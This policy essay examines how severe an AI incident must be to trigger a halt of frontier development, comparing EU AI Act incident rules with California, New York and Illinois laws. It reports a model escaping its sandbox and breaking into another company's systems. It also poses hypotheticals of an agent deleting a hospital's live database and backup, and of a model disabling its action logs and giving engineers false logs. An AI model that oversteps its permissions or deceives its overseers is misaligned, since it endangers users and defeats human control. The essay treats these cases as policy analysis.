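# How severe must an AI incident be to halt frontier AI development? Setting the damage threshold

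## What a severity threshold does in a rule for halting AI development

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, and a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build most of them. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed rules that would require these companies to halt some of their work after an AI incident, an event in which an AI system causes harm, contributes to it or acts outside its permitted bounds. The severity threshold is the minimum level of harm at which an incident triggers a halt.

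A rule to stop AI development after a "serious incident" can't be applied until someone states how serious the incident must be. If the drafters leave that open, the official applying the rule must decide it in the days after a disaster, over the developer's objections, and the developer can't know beforehand what it has to prevent. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which deals with a related kind of limit, gives a usable standard: a threshold should be specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict. "Serious" is too vague to meet that standard, while "fifty deaths" nearly meets it, though people can still argue about which deaths to count.

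### The parts of a halt rule

A complete rule has seven parts, of which the level is one.

1. The event: which occurrences count at all. A drafter has to choose, for example, whether to include a criminal's misuse of a model, or an accident inside the developer's own test environment.
2. The harm measured: deaths, injuries, money, hours without power or water.
3. The level: how much of that harm triggers the halt.
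4. The causal link: how closely the harm must connect to the AI system. The system might have to be the main cause, or it might be enough that it contributed.
5. The decision-maker: the developer, an outside auditor, a regulator or a minister.
6. What stops: access to a model, its operation or the training of new ones, at one company or at all of them.
7. The resumption condition: what the developer must show before the work restarts.

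Suppose a hospital group uses an AI agent built on a frontier model to free up server space. When deleting old files doesn't free enough, the agent deletes the live scheduling database and its backup. Six hospitals turn ambulances away for two days, and investigators attribute four deaths to the delays. Suppose also that a national regulator must halt a developer's training runs if it decides that an unintended action by the developer's frontier model was the main cause of at least a set number of deaths. The runs can resume once an auditor confirms that the developer has fixed the fault. A threshold of one death would stop the developer's training that week, while a threshold of ten would let its next model finish training on schedule, even though the agent has the same defect in both cases.

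The number of deaths also depended on luck. If the hospitals had kept paper schedules, perhaps nobody would have died, and the deletion would have been a near miss, an incident that did little or no harm but could have done much more. A threshold measured in deaths would never halt development after a near miss, however much investigators could learn from it about the model.

Whether a halt rule applies can depend on the causal link as well as the damage level. If the investigators had found that the main cause was the hospital group's decision to give the agent administrator rights, the rule above would not apply, even with a threshold of one death. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* sets out a framework for deciding when to escalate an incident beyond one country. The framework first checks whether AI was a causal factor and excludes matters such as military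 use, and later rates the harm on a five-level scale. This order saves work in clear cases, but in the hospital case it would mean arguing about server permissions before assessing the number of deaths.

Conditions for resuming development are easy to leave vague. When OpenAI paused training in September 2026, it promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Outsiders could not tell from this promise what evidence would be enough.

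### Four kinds of threshold

People who argue about thresholds for AI often mean different things by the word.

| Threshold | What it measures | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting threshold | Harm already done, or the type of event | The developer notifies an authority and may carry on working |
| Severity threshold | Harm already done | A halt begins |
| Risk threshold | The likelihood and severity of future harm | The developer adds safeguards or does not go ahead |
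| Capability threshold | What a model can do | The developer adds safeguards or does not go ahead |

Reporting an incident is a small burden, so a reporting threshold can be low, and the hospital incident would probably cross most of them. A halt is far more disruptive. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that would let the government order shutdowns, nevertheless uses the same definition for both. A "covered incident" would require the company to report within 15 days and would also permit the government to order a shutdown. With a shared definition, a legislator who widens it to learn about more incidents also widens the power to shut systems down.

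Risk thresholds come from older industries. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines them as limits on acceptable estimated risk, which combines the likelihood and severity of harm. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. For AI, the paper gives the example of a cap on how much a system may increase the chance that cybercriminals do a given amount of economic damage. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) floats a much broader threshold, requiring companies to incur less than 1% existential risk per month.

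The same figure can appear in a risk threshold and a severity threshold but mean different things. A risk threshold might require that the probability of an incident killing 50 people stay very low. A severity threshold of 50 deaths halts development only once 50 people have died, so 49 can die without a halt. A drafter who copies the figure from a definition of risk into a halt rule therefore changes its meaning, and the mistake may be hard to notice.

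Koessler and colleagues favor risk thresholds in principle but consider them too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions, because the risks of AI are extremely hard to estimate. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the latter. A capability threshold marks something a model can do, such as giving a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon, and testers can look for it before release. Nine of the twelve company safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) contained such thresholds. Many rules also mention training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter to identify models that need a closer look.

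None of the four can replace the others. Experts who took part in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed. They wanted several types of threshold, each with its own purpose, such as deciding whether to scrutinise a system further, pause its development or allow its deployment, and thought different types should use different metrics.

### Halting after an incident and halting after a failed test

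An early proposal for a conditional halt needed no incident at all. In September 2023, some months after an open letter had called for a general moratorium on the largest training runs, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme that a failed test would set off. It works as follows:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as discovering software vulnerabilities or developing biological weapons.
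2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing similar models. The developer also keeps them from release, restricts access to similar models already in use and holds back related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar work.
4. During the pause the developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes only when the model reaches a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggest making this stricter than the danger threshold that began the pause, for instance by requiring harder and more varied tests.

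Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. Developers might pause voluntarily under public pressure, bind themselves by contract, submit to a single shared auditor, or face a legal requirement. They found the shared auditor particularly promising and thought a legal requirement should eventually follow.

They call the danger threshold one of the most important and most difficult parts of the scheme, but they leave its level as an open question. They also cite a survey in which 93% of 51 experts agreed that labs should pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". "Sufficiently" is as undefined here as "serious" is in a rule about incidents, so a drafter who switches from incidents to tests still has to choose a number.

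A test can trigger a halt before anyone gets hurt, but the result depends on which test is used and on the people who run and interpret it. Alaga and Schuett worried that developers would train models to pass. A developer can also abandon its promise to act on the result. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if its models reached certain capability levels before it could put the matching safeguards in place. Williams and Freund report two of the company's reasons in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic argued that it would fall behind less careful competitors if it slowed down alone. It also argued that the old policy had given it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a capability level, since that would bring very costly safeguards or even a pause.

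Deaths and wrecked databases are harder to dismiss by changing definitions. Outsiders can often count them without the developer's help, which is a strong argument for including an incident trigger in the rule. But this evidence arrives only after the harm, and developers would still have an incentive to avoid a halt by disputing what caused it. The developer of the hospital agent would have every reason to blame the administrator rights.

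A rule can respond both to events that signal danger and to harm that has already occurred. The escalation framework in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* lists a few events that call for immediate action before anyone has confirmed harm, on the reasoning that the time to intervene is short. They include AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the loss of developer control, and the exfiltration of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy and run). For most other incidents, the framework considers how much harm occurred.

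### What "halt" can mean

After the hospital incident, a regulator could order at least three things. It could end customers' access to the model while letting the developer keep running it internally. It could stop all use of the model, including inside the company. Or it could stop training, which would leave the existing model in service but temporarily prevent the developer from making a stronger one.

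These orders hurt different people. Ending access to a widely used model would immediately hurt its customers, possibly including other hospitals whose agents had worked without trouble. A training halt would not immediately affect users, but it would hurt the developer, its investors and whoever would have benefited from the next model. Lifland and colleagues describe a way to enforce such a halt while keeping services running. The government could require companies to use all their computing power to run models for outside customers, leaving none for improving the models. However, a training halt would not stop an agent that is already deleting databases.

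So one damage threshold can't serve for all three. If a defective model is still doing damage, cutting off the affected use for a few days could make sense after a single death, or after none. The case for stopping a training run depends more on what the incident has revealed about the next model, which may share the defect and be more capable. Halting training at every company would need an even stronger reason. Alaga and Schuett note that a pause might cost developers millions or even billions of dollars, and they could not say how similar another company's model must be to the defective one before that company should stop too.

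Some company policies already set separate triggers for restricting deployment and pausing development. The AI company G42's policy is to restrict a model's deployment if it fails to reach the required deployment safeguards, and to pause further development of the model's capabilities if it fails to reach the required security. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds that Meta's policy has a detailed process for pausing development but nothing on withdrawing a released model, probably because Meta released its models openly. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can end access to it, so a threshold for withdrawing the model would have no effect, however low it was.

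The proposals and events of 2026 differed in what they halted. The U.S. House of Representatives bill lists stopping a model's operation, cutting off access and shutting the system down, but does not mention training. Its sponsor still wanted it passed in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). OpenAI's pauses that year stopped training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported the first pause, which followed an unreleased model's escape from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

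### Two ways to get the level wrong

A false alarm is a halt after an incident that did not reveal a danger worth halting for. Suppose the threshold is one death, the developer stops training, and engineers then find that any ordinary clean-up script with the same administrator rights would have deleted the same database. The developer has lost months of work, and nobody has learned anything about frontier models. A late halt comes after harm that a lower threshold would have prevented. Suppose the threshold is ten deaths, so training continues after the four deaths, and the developer's next model, with the same defect, wipes the dispatch system of a large city's ambulance service and thirty people die.

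Lowering the threshold makes late halts rarer and false alarms more common, and raising it does the opposite. Alaga and Schuett wanted a very high threshold because pausing is intrusive, but they also thought it crucial not to miss dangerous models. To reduce both kinds of error, a drafter has to change another part of the rule, for example by asking for a quick technical finding on whether the fault lies in the model.

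Each error can also damage later decisions. A threshold that is too low can cause repeated unnecessary pauses, after which people may ignore a justified warning. Alaga and Schuett compare this to the boy who cried wolf. If the threshold is so high that only a major disaster would reach it, the authorities who are supposed to order the halt may by then be unable to enforce one. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* gives the example of a severe pandemic that someone starts with the help of AI. It could burden governments so heavily that they lose the chance to regulate AI effectively, while frontier development continues at much the same pace.

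## What counts as a serious incident under EU law

A drafter who wants a ready-made severity threshold will probably find the European Union's first. As of July 2025 only the EU and China required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The EU's rules are in its AI Act, which uses the term "serious incident" for what a company must report. Article 3(49) defines this as an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four kinds of harm:

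1. the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health
2. a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
3. a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
4. serious harm to property or the environment

Under the EU AI Act, one death or serious injury is enough to make an incident serious. The definition sets no minimum number of victims, financial loss or length of outage. It closely resembles the definition of a serious AI incident from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. But the OECD also has a higher category, the "AI disaster", which *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* compares with the EU's definition. The Act has only one level, so it classes an incident that kills ten thousand people the same as one that kills a single person.

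### How the Commission reads the definition

According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), industry has broadly criticized the definition because the Act leaves many of its terms vague or undefined. The European Commission, the EU's executive, tried to clarify these terms in September 2025 with its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025). The draft covers "high-risk" AI systems, which are used in sensitive areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure.

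The Commission sets a low threshold for serious harm to health, which could be met even if the patient recovers fully. Such harm can include a new or prolonged hospital stay or a temporary impairment of a bodily function. It can also include medical treatment to prevent such an impairment, for instance a clinically relevant increase in the length of an operation.

The bar for infrastructure is much higher. A disruption can count as serious if it threatens lives, destroys key infrastructure or disrupts social and economic activities. That last phrase would cover almost any large outage, so the word "irreversible" does most of the filtering. The Commission's examples of irreversible disruption include:

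- damage that requires rebuilding physical infrastructure
- contamination of water, soil or air
- loss of patient data or civil registries that nobody can reliably restore
- a disabled power substation or rail junction that would take years to replace

A three-day national blackout would not meet this test if the power came back and all the equipment survived. But any death it caused would make it a serious incident under the heading of health.

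The Act does not say that a breach of fundamental rights must be "serious" to count, but the Commission in effect adds that condition. It wants reports only of breaches that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, because authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. Its examples are a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods, and a biometric system that often misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds.

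Damage to property must stop the property from serving its purpose. The cost of the damage is not decisive, but it should exceed 5% of the purchase price. This is the draft's only figure for the size of a harm. Because it is a proportion, a wrecked €400 laptop exceeds it, but €1 million of damage to a €30 million warehouse does not. The Commission also lists the effect on people's livelihoods, the permanence of the damage and its ripple effects, which would probably rule the laptop out. For environmental damage, the Commission borrows criteria from existing EU law, including how long the damage lasts, how far it extends and whether it is reversible.

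The word "indirectly" widens the definition further. The Commission treats an incident as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it, or probably would not have. This applies even if a human decision came between the incident and the harm. For example, if an AI system misreads a scan and a physician relies on that reading and chooses the wrong treatment, the system has indirectly harmed the patient.

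The Commission's one limit is that the customer must have used the system for its intended purpose or misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way, and the incident must not stem from users' own unexpected errors. In the hospital case from the previous section, the agent's deletion of the database would count as an indirect cause of the four deaths. But the agent's developer could argue that nobody expected a hospital to give a clean-up agent administrator rights. The draft contains no test for settling that argument.

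### Whether the reporting duty applies yet

Article 73 sets out the duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems. The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on this duty by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft almost two months late and, on its consultation page, *AI Act* (2025), invited comments until 7 November. In May 2026 the page still had only the draft, and no final version seems to have appeared since, so the readings above could still change.

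Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it may not yet cover any systems, because the EU amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that these rules now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. Legislators wrote in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that they delayed the rules because technical standards were late, as were the national bodies that would supervise companies and check their systems.

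Some systems will stay outside the duty even after those dates. If a company sells a recruitment tool to private firms before December 2027 and never significantly changes its design, the high-risk rules will not apply to the tool. AI built into cars and aircraft falls under separate laws. Article 73 requires providers of medical devices to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The Commission considers that the same limit applies to AI that helps run power, water and road traffic, because other EU laws already require reports of disruptions there. A halt rule that relied only on Article 73 reports would therefore miss many physical accidents, including some of the worst.

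### The deadlines and the ranking they imply

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* reproduces the deadlines, which run from the day the company becomes aware of the incident.

| Harm | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement (roughly, a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states) | 2 days |
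| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, and other breaches of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting deadlines make more sense as a ranking of urgency than of severity, so a drafter who needs to rank harms by severity shouldn't copy them. A ruined substation must be reported sooner than a death, and a discriminatory credit score used in several countries must be reported sooner than a death or a crippling injury. The limit is ten days whether one person dies or three hundred. A report can no longer help someone who has died, but an infrastructure failure can spread within hours, and a practice that crosses borders needs several authorities to act together.

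Companies may send an incomplete first report and finish it later. The Commission wants this first report within two days if an infrastructure disruption might be irreversible, so authorities will also receive reports of outages that engineers later repair. For a death, the company must report as soon as it suspects a causal link. Requiring reports on suspicion is sensible when the result is an inquiry, but suspicion would be a very weak basis for stopping a company's work.

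### The separate duty for general-purpose models

Since August 2025, frontier developers have had another duty, which covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act ties this category to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, providers of these models must track and document serious incidents. They must also report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national authorities. The hospital incident would probably reach regulators this way, because an agent that frees up server space is not on the high-risk list, but the model behind it could well have systemic risk.

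The definition in Article 3(49) does not fit this duty well, because it refers to AI systems and not to the models inside them. The Commission's draft guidance refers providers to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which contains voluntary commitments that companies can sign to help show that they comply. The Code keeps the reporting deadlines of two days for disruption to infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for most other harms. It adds a deadline of five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's weights and cases in which the model itself copies them out. After the first report, signatories send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

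In the cybersecurity category, unlike the others, a breach can qualify as a serious incident before anyone has suffered physical harm. A breach was also the first big test of the duty to report. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office, but commentators disagreed about whether it had to. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argued in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, thought the Act may not have required a report. Different evaluators should reach the same verdict when they apply the definition, and it falls well short of that standard if specialists can't agree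 on whether the best-known AI incident of the year qualified.

### What authorities may order after an incident

No level of harm automatically triggers a halt under the AI Act. A national authority that receives an Article 73 report must take "appropriate measures" within seven days. For these measures, the Act refers to the EU's general law on product safety checks, under which withdrawal or recall depends on whether the product presents a serious risk. This is a judgment about future harm, so an authority might withdraw a system that has hurt nobody, or let one that has killed someone stay on sale after a repair.

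Under the AI Act's own procedure, an authority with sufficient reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority must require the company to fix it, withdraw it from the market or recall it, normally within 15 working days at most. If the company fails to act, the authority can impose restrictions itself. The authority can also demand changes to a system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. When one company makes both the model and the system built on it, the AI Office usually takes over these powers.

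The Act comes closest to a halt rule in Article 76, which covers tests of AI systems in real-world conditions, such as a trial of a triage tool in a working hospital. An authority that learns of a serious incident may suspend or end the test, but it is not required to, and only the test stops.

Article 93 lets the Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The only condition is that this be "necessary and appropriate". The condition is stricter for requesting extra safeguards against systemic risk, because an evaluation must first have raised serious and substantiated concern. None of the listed measures refers to training. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models in research and development that are not yet on the market, although the Hugging Face break-in began in a developer's own tests.

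The Commission has used its discretion cautiously so far. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about how many recent incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. In an open letter to the European Council, which brings together the leaders of the member states, three civil society groups and several researchers called for the Commission to follow up its requests with the full range of its powers, up to fines and removal from the market. These powers had applied only since August, so the slow start is weak evidence of how the Commission would respond to a disaster. But it does show that a regulator with a halt power and no fixed threshold can spend the first four months asking questions.

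### Using the definition as a severity threshold

Suppose a legislature copied Article 3(49) unchanged into a halt rule, so that any serious incident stopped the training of new models at the company whose model was involved. Three ordinary failures would then each be enough:

- A hospital's triage assistant rates a patient as low risk, the doctor misses an infection, and the patient spends an extra week in hospital.
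- A recruitment tool turns down applicants with foreign-sounding names at several large employers.
- A farm's irrigation agent opens the wrong valve and ruins the only tractor.

All three deserve an investigation, but none reveals much about whether the developer's next model will be dangerous. The people affected in each case need someone to fix or withdraw the product, and stopping a training run would not help them.

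Such incidents would also be frequent. If the triage assistant advised on ten million patients a year, and one piece of advice in 200,000 put somebody in hospital or prolonged their stay, this one product would cause 50 serious incidents a year, or about one a week. If each incident halted training for a month, training would never restart. Yet the assistant might be making fewer mistakes than the nurses who did the job before. The definition covers the harm a system causes but not the harm it prevents, so a developer would face more halts as more people used its model, even if the model was getting safer.

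The reporting threshold is deliberately low. The Commission describes the purpose of Article 73 as an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns. Authorities need many reports to see a pattern, including many about incidents that turn out to be minor. If the same threshold triggered a halt, those minor incidents would cause false alarms.

If meeting the definition triggered a halt, companies would also be slower to report incidents and less candid about them. Act legal notes that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, which makes it easier for companies to come forward. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident although it may not have had to. A company that expected a report to stop its training would have good reason to wait, to argue that the customer had made an unexpected error, or to describe the disruption as reversible. Regulators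 would then lose much of the information they need to recognise a danger that justifies a halt.

Raising the numbers would make false alarms rarer, but it would not help catch events that do little measurable damage. The Commission lists the discriminatory recruitment tool as an example of a serious incident, but lawyers still dispute whether a model caused one when it broke out of its test environment and into another company's systems. Hennis, in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (2026), places another case of misbehaviour by OpenAI's models, involving a wiki, below the Act's threshold. For someone deciding whether to train a more capable model, the escape is much stronger evidence of danger than the recruitment tool. A halt rule based on Article 3(49) would therefore need higher thresholds for the harms the article lists and a separate trigger for loss of control.

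## What counts as a critical safety incident in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have come closer than the EU to the kind of definition a halt rule needs. Their laws set high thresholds for casualties and damage, and they treat loss of control as a separate kind of incident. California acted first, with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. The other two states copied most of its definitions into laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and some duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

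### What California means by catastrophic risk

Under SB 53, developers must report a "critical safety incident" after it happens. The law's other central term, "catastrophic risk", refers to something that might happen and that large developers must plan for.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will play a material part in "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or in property damage or losses above $1 billion. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

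1. gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
2. acts with no meaningful human oversight and either carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
3. evades the control of its developer or user

The law counts deaths and serious injuries together, and the total must exceed 50, so 51 serious injuries reach the threshold even if everyone survives. The legislature did not define "serious injury", so a borderline count could depend on whether a concussion qualifies. Intangible property counts, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not. Without that exception, one alarming news story could reach the threshold by cutting a developer's market value by a billion dollars.

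The single-incident requirement excludes some very large harms. Suppose a criminal sets an AI agent to defraud pensioners and leaves it running for a year, and it takes $200,000 from each of 10,000 people. The losses total $2 billion, but the developer's lawyers could argue that these were 10,000 separate incidents. The list of covered conduct excludes other large harms. If an AI medical assistant recommended the wrong dose of a drug and 200 patients died, the deaths would probably fall outside the definition, because nobody built a weapon, the model committed no crime on the list and it did not evade anyone's control.

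There are also three explicit exclusions. The first covers information that people could find in much the same form in a textbook or any other source besides a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). The second covers lawful activity of the federal government. The third covers harm that a model caused in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to it.

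### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The amount of harm needed for a critical safety incident varies enormously between the four categories in the statute.

**Harm from a catastrophic risk.** The most severe category is harm "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". This most naturally means that more than 50 people actually died or were seriously injured, or that the damage actually exceeded $1 billion. But the wording is ambiguous because the legislature used the definition of a risk to define an event. Suppose an attacker uses a model's expert help to release a nerve agent in a crowded station. The attack could have killed thousands, but good ventilation limits the deaths to twelve. The developer would argue that the catastrophe never materialized. A prosecutor could answer that the risk was catastrophic and that the twelve deaths resulted from it. SB 53 requires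 courts to interpret it liberally, which slightly helps the prosecutor. A halt rule can avoid this dispute by stating the number of actual casualties.

The required harm drops to any death or bodily injury, even a broken wrist, if the cause is loss of control of a frontier model. SB 53 does not define "loss of control", so the argument will be about the cause. The four deaths in the hospital case are far below the threshold of 50, so the developer would have to report them only if the agent's deletion of the database was a loss of control. The agent did something nobody wanted, but it was using permissions that the hospital group had given it, and there had been no failed attempt to stop it.

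**Stolen or altered weights.** The third category covers unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes to them or their removal, if this results in death or bodily injury. A theft that hurt nobody would not count, even if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the most capable model in the world. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, calls for a report of such a theft within five days. SB 53's whistleblower protections use a slightly wider definition, which also includes thefts that lead to property damage.

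The fourth category, **deception**, requires no harm. It applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Suppose a model doing routine coding work inside the company switches off the software that records its actions and gives the engineers a false log. The company may have to report this even though nobody was hurt. It would not have to if researchers had staged the situation to test whether the model would do this.

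These categories produce an odd ranking. On the natural reading, a developer need not report a chemical attack in which its model's help led to 40 deaths, but must report a model that escapes control and breaks one person's wrist. This makes some sense if the state mainly wants to learn about models, since a model that escapes control is a warning whatever damage it does. But the chemical attack would also show that the model's safeguards against helping with weapons had failed.

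A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer finds that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Because the shorter deadline depends on the danger still to come, it applies to a deceptive model that has hurt nobody but could soon kill or seriously injure someone. The developer would have 15 days to report an attack that killed 60 people and is over.

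### How 100 became 50

SB 53 was State Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt to regulate frontier AI. His first bill, SB 1047 of 2024, used the term "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from certain crimes that a model committed with limited human oversight, as well as other harms of comparable severity. The bill did not specify a number for "mass casualties".

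Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In the passages of his veto message that the legislature's analysts later quoted, he objected that the bill covered only the largest models and ignored whether people used them in high-risk settings. He did not dispute the level of harm in those passages. He also wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", which is a fair objection to any rule that acts only after mass casualties.

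In July 2025, SB 53 had a casualty threshold of 100. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that month, called this a "high threshold" that would capture only "the most dire situations". That is a reason to choose a high number, but not to choose 100 over 60 or 500. By September the threshold was 50. The committee's new analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), states this number without giving a reason for it or identifying who asked for the change.

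Halving the number made the bill stricter, but lawmakers also narrowed it in ways that probably matter more:

- In July, any unauthorized access to a model's weights was an incident. The final law requires a death or injury.
- In July, loss of control counted if it caused damage to "rights in money or property". The final law dropped this.
- In July, any deception of the developer outside a test designed to elicit it counted. The final law requires a materially increased catastrophic risk.
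- In July, a catastrophic risk could arise from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which would have covered the year of fraud against pensioners. The final law kept only the single incident.

The committee listed the limits on incident categories and a cut in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million among the changes made to answer the bill's opponents. The change in the casualty figure, taken alone, would have made the bill look tougher. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the law.

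### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version also used the term "critical harm", which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damages. The change from 100 to 50 came out of a negotiation over the whole bill. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened a veto unless she could replace the entire text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. She and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, compromised by replacing much of it. Hochul signed the resulting amendments on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*.

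The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same threshold as California's law, more than 50 people or $1 billion, and the same list of conduct, exclusions and four kinds of incident. So does SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the state's governor signed in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard. Their agreement is not independent evidence that 50 is about right, because California chose the figure without publishing a reason and the other two states followed.

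The states differ more on timing. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. In New York and Illinois, that period can begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. In California it begins when the developer discovers the incident, so a company might investigate for weeks before accepting that it has discovered one.

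The table shows every level in the three laws and their earlier versions. "Casualties" means deaths and serious injuries together.

| Law | Level | Legal consequence |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Mass casualties or, for some kinds of harm, $500 million in damage | Safeguards and a shutdown capability before training; no release if the risk of such harm is unreasonable |
| SB 53, July 2025 version | Risk of more than 100 casualties or over $1 billion in damage | Developer publishes its safety protocol, and reports within 15 days if the harm occurs |
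| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | At least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damages | Developer keeps a safety framework and reports safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Final laws in all three states | Risk of more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage | Large developer publishes how it assesses and reduces the risk (in Illinois, from 2028) |
| Final laws in all three states | Harm from such a risk materializing | Report within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York, Illinois) |
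| Final laws in all three states | Any death or bodily injury from loss of control, or from stolen or altered weights | Same report |
| Final laws in all three states | No harm, but a model deceives its developer outside a test designed to elicit this, showing materially increased catastrophic risk | Same report |
| Final laws in all three states | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Developer tells a suitable authority within 24 hours |

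### What happens once a level is reached

California's Office of Emergency Services must review every incident report from a developer and may pass it on to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. The public can't obtain the reports through a records request. New York and Illinois have similar arrangements.

This secrecy makes it hard to find out how often incidents reach the reporting threshold. California takes reports through an online portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, but it does not seem to have published an official count. Assembly member Jacqui Irwin told a legislative hearing that AI companies in California "have reported a number of incidents in recent months". The CalMatters transcript excerpt contains no figure, and she may have meant public announcements rather than reports under SB 53. California must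 produce anonymized annual summaries beginning on 1 January 2027, New York a year later and Illinois by January 2029. Until California produces its first summary, drafters can't use its experience to predict how many halts a rule based on these categories would cause.

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to report an incident, failing to publish a required document, making a misleading statement or breaking its own published safety framework. In New York and Illinois, the limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest developer that counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the fines do not apply to them. A company whose model kills 51 people owes nothing under these provisions if it followed its framework and reported on time,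 although the victims could still sue under other laws.

None of the three laws requires a halt, no matter how many people die. SB 1047 would have gone further by letting the attorney general ask a court for an injunction. A drafter looking for a power to order a shutdown after an incident has to turn to the federal bills.

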